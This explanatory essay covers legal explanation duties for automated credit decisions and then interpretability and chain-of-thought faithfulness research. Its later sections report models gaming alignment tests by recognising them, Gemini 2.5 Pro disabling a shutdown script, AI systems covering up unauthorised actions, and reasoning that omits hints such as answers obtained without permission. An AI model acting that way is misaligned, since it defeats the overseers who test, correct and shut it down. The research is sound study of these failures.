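Wachter and colleagues discuss three uses for an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future decisions. The most useful statement for the applicant can depend on the use. If the lender's records include a loan that she has already repaid, the statement about debt gives her a reason to check the records, while the statement about income might send her looking for a better job. If she lives on a fixed pension, the statement about income is of little use as advice. Because there are only two features, the lender can give her both statements.

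A real model may have dozens of features, so the lender has to choose which to report. Reporting only those the applicant can change would have served CK badly. The factors on the expert's list included date of birth and sex, which she could not change but might well have wanted to object to.

Counterfactuals can also leave out data that the model used. If the lender's score used postcodes too, the statements about income and debt could both be true without revealing that. The Court wants people to understand which of their data went into the decision, so a lender relying on counterfactuals should also list the data used.

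Each statement holds only if the rest of the file stays the same, but changing one figure often changes others. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays €35,000 but has to borrow €5,000 for a car to get there. Her income is now 3.5 and her debt 1.5, so she scores 2.5, less than before. If she instead works overtime to pay off her debt, her higher income and lower debt both raise her score. The model's formula doesn't include cars or overtime, and predicting their effects would require a causal account of the applicant's circumstances. "You would have passed with an income of €35,000" therefore describes this decision, and a lender that rewrites it as "earn €35,000 and we will approve you" makes a promise the model can't support. The lender may also have changed the model by the time she reapplies.

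Wachter and colleagues relate counterfactuals to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a network give a different answer. In a complicated credit model, the nearest approved file could be one that no real person has, such as one listing an account older than its owner. The lender can restrict the search to realistic files, but it then has to decide which files are realistic.

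Counterfactuals appeal to companies with trade secrets because they do not require publishing the formula, but they can still reveal part of it. Raising income by 0.5 has the same effect as cutting debt by one-third, so a competitor who knows that the score is linear can work out that debt counts 1.5 times as much as income. If enough refused applicants compared letters, they would soon be able to work out a simple scorecard.

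### Decisions with a person involved

CK relied on a right that applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank whose loan officer looks at a score before refusing an application might argue that the right does not apply, even though the experiments on advice suggest that people often follow such scores.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it based on an AI system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide for businesses on agentliability-eu.pages.dev,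 points out that the right applies even when a human is involved in the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR.

The original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the date of application. On 27 July 2026, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems as the most consequential change, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the first of the new dates. The Act's general date of application did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

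Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, so it has probably applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could argue that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for those systems have not yet taken effect. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, a refused applicant should also make her request under the GDPR if she can.

### American refusal notices

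American law covers credit refusals whether a person or a model made the decision, but it requires less detail. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant and must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

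The notice must name the factors that the lender actually scored, but it need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. One comment gives "length of residence" as an acceptable reason, although the phrase doesn't indicate that the residence was too short. The lender must also disclose any real reason, even one that makes little sense to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. Under these rules, the applicant in the worked example might receive a letter whose only explanation is the word "debt".

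That seems to fall short of what Congress hoped for. According to a 1976 Senate report quoted by law.co, giving reasons would educate consumers about their credit and give them a chance to correct mistakes. The report's examples included "their short residence in the area", which tells the applicant more than "length of residence" does.

Comparison with applicants who just passed is one method the comments allow for choosing reasons. Another is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. With either method, the lender reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The table applies both methods to the example, using invented averages.

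| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Shortfall on income, in points | Shortfall on debt, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| All applicants | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The reason for the refusal is income under the first method and debt under the second. Both methods are officially acceptable, but the applicant would not learn which one the lender used.

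The CFPB once had guidance on how this applies to AI. In a May 2022 circular, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). This closely resembles the European Court's position on complexity. Another circular, released in 2023 and printed in the Federal Register the next year (CFPB, 2024), dealt with lenders who tick an inaccurate reason for refusal on a sample form. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

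The regulation that the circulars interpreted remained in force after their withdrawal. In April 2026 the CFPB amended it, Regulation B, to state that the underlying statute does not recognise liability for disparate impact, where a policy unintentionally harms one group more than others. The agency's summary of the rule, in *Regulations and policy*, mentions no change to refusal notices, and the comments on reasons in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* are unchanged. An applicant can therefore still demand accurate reasons, but if they reveal that a model relies on postcodes, she may now find it harder to challenge this under the statute.

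One report suggests that the CFPB has reissued its guidance on algorithms. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May with much the same content as the first withdrawn circular, 2022-03. The CFPB's list of recent actions does not include a new circular, so the column may have confused the two.

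Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct inaccuracies. This would help an applicant whose file still lists a loan she has repaid, but it would not by itself tell her whether that loan affected the decision.

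### Whether an attribution would satisfy the law

A lender that uses a neural network might want to meet these duties with a post hoc attribution method such as SHAP. Neither the European judgment nor Regulation B specifies a technique, so the lender has to show that the method's output is what the law requires.

The lender's case is strongest for an additive scorecard. If the baseline is the group of people who narrowly passed, SHAP gives the applicant −1 for income and 0 for debt, which are the shortfalls in the first row of the table. Regulation B accepts any method that produces results substantially similar to those of the two it describes, so this use of SHAP should comply.

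The comparison does not work for a neural network, because the official methods start from the applicant's points for each factor and a neural network does not assign points to factors. The lender would be using SHAP to create those quantities, so there would be nothing definite for its results to be similar to. The lender could argue that Shapley values are a natural extension of points to models whose features interact. But different attribution methods often identify different features as most important, and a regulator could fairly ask why the lender's choice of method should determine the reasons the applicant receives.

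Errors in feature attributions could also break the rule. A version of SHAP that credits features the model ignores could lead the lender to list a factor it never scored. If a debt was a principal reason for the refusal, a misleading attribution of zero could keep it off the notice, and Regulation B forbids leaving out any principal reason. In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular has since been withdrawn, but a lender still cannot know that its reasons are accurate without validating them in some such way.

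SHAP compares a model's outputs without examining the steps in between, but that alone probably does not disqualify it as a description of the "procedure" under the GDPR. The Court of Justice thought a counterfactual might be sufficient, and a counterfactual does not describe those steps either. The Court appears to require true statements about how the person's data affected the result, which a company can give without understanding every activation.

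CK cannot learn from SHAP values what result different data would have produced, which is the kind of information the Court suggested giving her. A lender could use SHAP to find the features most worth testing, rerun the model with those features changed, singly and in combination, and include the results in the letter. A lender that uses a scorecard can skip this search and take the reasons directly from the points.

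## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

A lender can truthfully tell an applicant which debts lowered her score without knowing the steps a neural network took to compute it. Interpretability researchers want to know those steps. Addition is a good example because readers can check the answer and follow more than one way of reaching it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model made by their employer, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, then compared what they found with the model's own explanation.

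### Two paths to 95

Claude gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school, saying that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model. One estimates the size of the sum. Components that respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 activate another component for sums near 92. The other deals only with last digits. Components for a 6 and a 9 activate one for sums ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15.

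The model then combines the two results. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 leads to 95. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step, because its estimate of the whole sum already includes the ten that a pupil would carry.

Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, and a pupil could learn addition from it. But it is a poor report of Claude's own computation because it leaves out the estimate and describes a sequence, ones first and tens second, where the researchers found parallel paths. To check whether the conversation had changed the method, they traced the 95 in the conversation back through the model and found the same components as for the bare sum.

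Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, in which people carry the one, while it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to improve its predictions, which did not require it to use the textbook method internally.

The difference would matter to an engineer investigating wrong answers. If Claude answered 85 instead of 95, its self-explanation would suggest a forgotten carry, but an estimate of 89 would produce the same mistake. An engineer looking only for forgotten carries would not expect errors on sums like 31 + 54, which has nothing to carry, but an estimate of 91 would turn the correct 85 into 95.

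### Building a more readable copy

Claude is a transformer. It breaks text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token with units called neurons. Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons.

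The researchers worked around this in six steps:

1. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Claude's MLP layers using 30 million units called features, which often stand for recognisable concepts. Only a few are active at once.
2. They labelled features by reading passages of text that activate them.
3. For each prompt, they recorded the gaps between the second network's activations and Claude's as "error nodes", and copied Claude's attention patterns unchanged.
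4. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and their effects on each other as arrows.
5. They removed the points and arrows that contributed little, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
6. They went back to Claude itself, suppressed or replaced a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

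The third step can be written as

y = Σ aᵢdᵢ + e

where y is the output of an MLP layer, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the pattern that the feature adds to the output, and e is the error. Because the researchers add the error back, the copy gives Claude's answer on that prompt however badly the features describe the computation. Getting 95 from the copy is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. The evidence has to come from the sixth step.

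### Testing the graph on Claude itself

In the clearest test, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also included a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Damaging a model can spoil its answer in many ways, so a specific wrong answer that the graph predicts is much better evidence for the graph than just any wrong answer.

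They made a similar swap with the last-digit path. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in some academic citations, including one for volume 36 of a journal, published in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Evidently the feature contributes to addition even in text without a plus sign.

This swap does not rule out carrying, however, because 9 plus 9 also carries a one. A swap to digits that don't carry would be more informative. The table compares the two kinds of swap and gives the expected answers for 36 + 59 if the tens digits, or the estimate near 92, stayed the same.

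| Last digits after the swap | If the model carries | If it combines an estimate with a last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 4 | 93 | 93 |
| 1 and 2 | 83 | 93 |

The evidence supports calling Claude's self-explanation a poor report of the main computation, but it can't establish that Claude never carries. The Dallas graph contained both a two-step path and a shortcut, and Claude could likewise have a carrying mechanism alongside the two paths that the features failed to capture.

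Some results that seem to confirm the graph are not evidence for it, because the researchers' technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, and any direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. After that layer the graph can be wrong, either because mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh those in it or because a chain of effects in the graph doesn't exist in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues call the second failure "mechanistic unfaithfulness" and regard changes in Claude's actual output as the most important evidence.

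An intervention that works only at unusually high activations is weaker evidence of what features do in ordinary use. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, for example, researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, which they call unnatural.

### How much the graphs leave out

The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the poems. For the rest, they could not tell whether Claude had no plan or they had failed to detect it.

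Error nodes have no interpretation, so if much of the path to an answer runs through them, the graph shows that something is missing but not what it is.

Another gap was that a graph could show information moving from one token to another but not why the model moved it, because the researchers had copied the attention patterns. In one example they found, when Claude gives the opposite of "small" in French, the features for "opposite" seem to act mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph cannot represent.

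Later work has begun to fill this gap. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions that the same model answered perfectly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to a refusal feature that reduced attention to the correct option. Counteracting that single feature raised accuracy to 93%.

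### More than one circuit

One objection to any claimed circuit is that a different circuit may explain the same behaviour equally well, which researchers call a failure of identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases of methods finding explanations in random networks, but treats this failure as the deeper problem.

Suppose a model has two components, P and Q, that each look up the last digit of a sum, and either alone is enough for a correct answer. One researcher removes Q, sees that the model still adds correctly, and reports a circuit through P. Another removes P and reports a circuit through Q. Both circuits reproduce every answer. A third researcher who suppresses one component at a time sees no change in the answers and might conclude that neither component matters.

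Further experiments can settle this case, since suppressing both P and Q would ruin the answer. An attribution graph would also help somewhat, because it starts from all the active features instead of searching for the smallest set that works. Both components should appear in the graph unless the researchers prune one. As Wiegreffe and Pinter argued about attention weights, finding a second explanation doesn't necessarily make the first one false.

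These replies do less to answer a doubt about the features. The graph describes Claude using the second network's features, and another such network might divide the same activations into different concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post reviewing the field, reports that teams mapping the features of the same model got different results. Interventions can show that two graphs both predict Claude's behaviour, but they may not show which one, if either, divides the computation correctly.

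### Labels and readers

The labels in a graph are also people's interpretations. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers labelled "God" responded to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as very rough.

Descriptions of addition features can be checked unusually strictly because every sum in a range can be listed, whereas no comparable list exists of every text that is or isn't about God. A plot of each addition feature shows its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. "One number ends in 6 and the other in 9" and "the sum ends in 5" both fit 36 + 59, but the first is true of 200 of these sums and the second of 1,000, so they are easy to distinguish on a plot.

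Even the addition labels take some interpretation outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements where the model predicted that a period would end at minute 45. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so the researchers concluded that the model was adding 6 and 39. That is a good explanation, but someone looking for a 6 and a 9 could probably find them in most tables of numbers.

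The researchers' main safeguard is to fix the labels and groups before they measure the effects of an intervention, so that they can't adjust a label to fit the result. A label can still predict the effects in one experiment but be too narrow or too broad for the next.

Even a correct graph may be of little use to non-specialists. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interactive interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn. Their published diagrams are much simpler, but the researchers acknowledge that the simplifications are subjective and lose information. In the study's medical scenario, Claude suggests a follow-up question about a patient, but this is a textbook case meant to demonstrate the method, and no doctor used the graph to make a decision.

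Most people arguably don't need to read the graph, because a specialist can tell them that Claude estimates the sum and looks up the last digit. Anyone who can add will understand this explanation, and by DARPA's definition it would do more than the graph to make the system explainable. But the listener has to trust the specialist's choice of what to mention, as a loan applicant trusts an officer who mentions only some of her deductions. Other specialists should therefore be able to examine the full graph.

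### The pragmatic turn

These difficulties and rapid progress in AI have led some leading research groups to change their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, though they can't rule out achieving it with more time and investment. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin said the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

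The team now starts from a safety problem and measures progress with a proxy task, an objective task chosen because success on it would persuade them that they had made progress on the problem itself. In their main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team identified a pattern of activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate then rose to roughly 8%.

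The safety investigators learned from this result that they couldn't take the zero at face value, and they didn't need a map of the circuit that recognises tests to find this out. The 8% is harder to interpret, because subtracting activations might also disturb behaviour in other ways. Subtracting unrelated patterns of the same size would help separate the two effects.

Nanda and colleagues judge their own earlier research by the same standard. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few concepts. They tracked how accurately the rewritten activations matched the originals, but found it unclear what a somewhat smaller error meant. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from these concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider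 sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal hidden in a model, but think simpler methods usually work better once a researcher knows what to study.

Sometimes the simpler method doesn't involve looking inside the model. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied, so they didn't investigate further.

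Researchers thus now test internal explanations by whether they help an investigator, as well as by whether interventions come out as predicted. Tests of usefulness cannot replace tests of faithfulness, because people can benefit from an explanation that misdescribes the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of misleading highlights showed. A well-designed task can test both. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. The organisers could check the answer, which is rarely possible with a model's reasoning. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerges in ordinary training.

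Critics worry about what this approach will neglect. One commenter on the announcement argued that scientists can seldom say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources. If researchers must always compete with methods that need fewer and ignore the internals, only the work that wins the comparison will survive, whether or not it produces understanding.

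Nanda and colleagues agree that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though they report disagreeing among themselves about how much. They think researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it. They advise exploring for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the findings help with any objective task. That seems a reasonable way for a team to decide how to spend its time, but it does not show that complete understanding is impossible or worthless.

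### Cammarata and the readable neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the idea that neurons are too muddled to read directly. If he is right, researchers might be able to study a model's own neurons without building a replacement network and its error nodes. Cammarata had helped spread the idea he was challenging. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he co-wrote an influential 2020 study of circuits in image models and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically.

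Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These further cases make his account more convincing because nobody would expect them from a list of only cats and cars.

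He calls the more general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One neuron in a language model responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. Each neuron can respond in two directions, called "poles", which he counted separately. He estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

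The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and even the two GPT-2 XL figures may reflect different standards for what counts as interpreting a neuron. Sampling error matters less, since with 500 neurons it is only about four percentage points either way.

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The "diy" neuron illustrates the disagreement. Cammarata would count it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, on the grounds that the network treats them as similar. But someone who has to predict when the neuron will respond, and couldn't have guessed the third meaning from the first, may not care how the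 meanings are related.

A clever interpreter can also find a common theme in almost any collection of examples. Cammarata could address this by having people use each neuron's description to predict its responses to new text, and by running the same audit on neurons from a network with random weights. He describes his essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

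Nanda also raised the problem that even accurate labels for individual neurons may not show what the neurons do together. Hindustan Times reports his concern that a neuron for pointed objects could combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The example is fanciful, but 36 + 59 presents the same problem on a small scale. A reader who knew the labels "near 92" and "ends in 5" would still have to find out how the model combines them to get 95. Cammarata expects working out these combinations to become easier as researchers label more of the network, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing.

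### What Anthropic's investigators need

Anthropic has also moved away from complete decomposition. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of detail.

AI systems, including Claude, have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. The model's own answers may be unreliable, since Claude gave an inaccurate account of how it did a simple sum that it had got right. Investigators also can't choose a convenient prompt, as the researchers could in the 2025 study. A method that gives satisfying results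 on a quarter of prompts may not work on the one that led to the incident.

Lindsey also fears that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. His team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's activations while it is in use. Such a monitor could be useful without tracing a complete circuit if it raises an alarm when the model is about to misbehave and raises few false alarms.

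## Chain of thought as an explanation

The easiest way to investigate a language model is to read what it writes. Many models now work through a problem in text before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an ideal explanation because it is in ordinary language and deals with the particular case. Unlike a SHAP chart, it can also be part of the computation that produced the answer.

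A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 86. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it can add those figures to get 4,042. If a researcher changes the 282 to 292 and lets the model continue, it may well answer 4,052, which would show that its answer depends on the written steps.

A justification that comes after the answer can't have influenced it, and will be accurate only if the model can report what it did earlier. For example, after adding 36 and 59, Claude said that it had carried the one, but this was not accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reserves "chain of thought" for steps that come before the prediction and calls other free-text reasons natural language explanations.

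An answer that follows written reasoning may not depend on it, because the answer may in effect be determined before the model writes a word. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested for this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. The results varied greatly between tasks. On some, the model usually gave the same answer however much of its reasoning they removed, so the reasoning was closer to a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

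### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Even when an answer depends on the written steps, it may also depend on something those steps leave out. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. They gave the models multiple-choice questions along with a cue that favoured one option. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user said they thought a certain option was right.

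When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The chains of thought gave other reasons for the wrong answer. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

Models also answered questions about two people from different social groups, first with weak evidence about each person and then with that evidence swapped. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. But the models often chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times, and cited whichever evidence supported that choice.

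Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint about the answer. The six kinds of hint included attributing an answer to a Stanford professor, placing it in the question's metadata, and telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. They adjusted the results for switches that would have happened by chance.

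Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both acknowledged it more often than older models that do not reason at length, but less often on harder questions. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that acknowledged it, so the models were not omitting it simply to be brief.

The researchers then looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that earn a reward, in this case for the final answer alone. Such training could make chains of thought more faithful, because a model that relies more on its written reasoning should write down more of what matters. Acknowledgement of hints rose early in training but levelled off at 28% on a broad set of exam questions and 20% on a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

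In another experiment, the model was rewarded during training for giving wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six versions of the experiment it acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. This would be expected if following a hint and reporting it are separate skills, since training rewarded only the first. Lindsey and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why Claude inaccurately describes how it adds numbers.

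### What an omission shows

In these experiments, the model's answer changed when researchers added the hint, which is good evidence that the hint mattered. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint therefore leaves out a cause of the answer. Someone who read only the chain would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

The written steps may still have affected the answer, even though they omit the hint. The hint may have made one option more likely at the start, and the model may then have generated arguments for and against that option before selecting it. The omission also does not show that the model deliberately hid the hint's influence, since it may have had no way to tell which parts of the prompt had influenced it.

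The 25% is also not the share of all Claude's reasoning that was faithful. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way as easily. If it can only get the calculation right by writing out the intermediate results, readers can check those results in its chain of thought.

A common reply to the hint experiments is that an explanation need not list every cause, and Miller found that people's explanations rarely do. A model's answers always depend on the wording of the question and on vast amounts of training text, but people don't call a chain of thought unfaithful for leaving those out. If a hint is correct and the chain of thought proves the answer without mentioning the hint, a student can still learn the proof from it.

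The reply works less well for someone who wants to know why the model chose (C) when it would otherwise have chosen (B). The hint explains that difference, even if other causes also contributed to the answer. A supervisor whose model has just used an answer it believed it had obtained without permission would want to know that first. The hint experiments therefore give developers good reason not to assume that nothing improper influenced an answer just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it, though the rest of the chain can still be useful.

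### Predicting a model from its explanations

Tests based on cues also work only if the cues still mislead the model. As models improve, this happens less often, so researchers have fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admitted that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

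Their paper, which appeared as a preprint in February and later at the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from a different idea, that someone who reads a faithful explanation should become better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if a model says that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same.

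The test involves two models. The reference model answers a question and explains its answer. The predictor, another language model, then sees a related question and has to guess how the reference model will answer it. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it, and in both cases it knows the original question and answer. If the accuracies of the two sets of guesses are A₀ and A₁, then

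normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produce. If a predictor is right about 70 of 100 related questions without explanations and 80 with them, the gain is 10 out of a possible 30, or 33%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help overall, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse. The score is a net figure, so the explanations in this example could have corrected 14 guesses and spoiled four.

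The result depends heavily on which related questions the researchers choose. Editing questions at random can produce patients with inconsistent medical details, and questions too far from the original test something other than the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. This explanation can't show whether the model will also judge that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight the model would give for the bill.

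They therefore took related questions from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Their seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. Every question had two possible answers. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

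The 18 reference models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five smaller or cheaper models served as predictors. The reference models explained their answers either before or after giving them, in random order. The conclusions also held when the predictors received a model's chain of thought instead of the explanation it had written for the user.

Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over the models, the normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes records but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, and the Gemma models showed a similar trend, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

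Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because no one can perfectly predict a model that sometimes answers the same question differently. The researchers estimated this effect for two models by having them answer each question many times. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

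### Explanations that mislead every observer

Some explanations can do harm even when explanations help on average. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer.

| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
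| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The women survived both times, and anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second choice incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The case closely resembles the questions about stereotypes that Turpin and colleagues gave to much older models.

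It does not seem typical, however. The researchers checked which features, when changed, made misleading explanations more common. For income predictions, the main ones were education and occupation. Changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation 1.4 or 1.6 times as likely (the paper gives both figures), while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. For breast cancer, changing radiation therapy had the largest effect, making such an explanation 1.83 times as likely, although the degree of malignancy had more influence on the models' answers. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant features, and were not covering up social bias.

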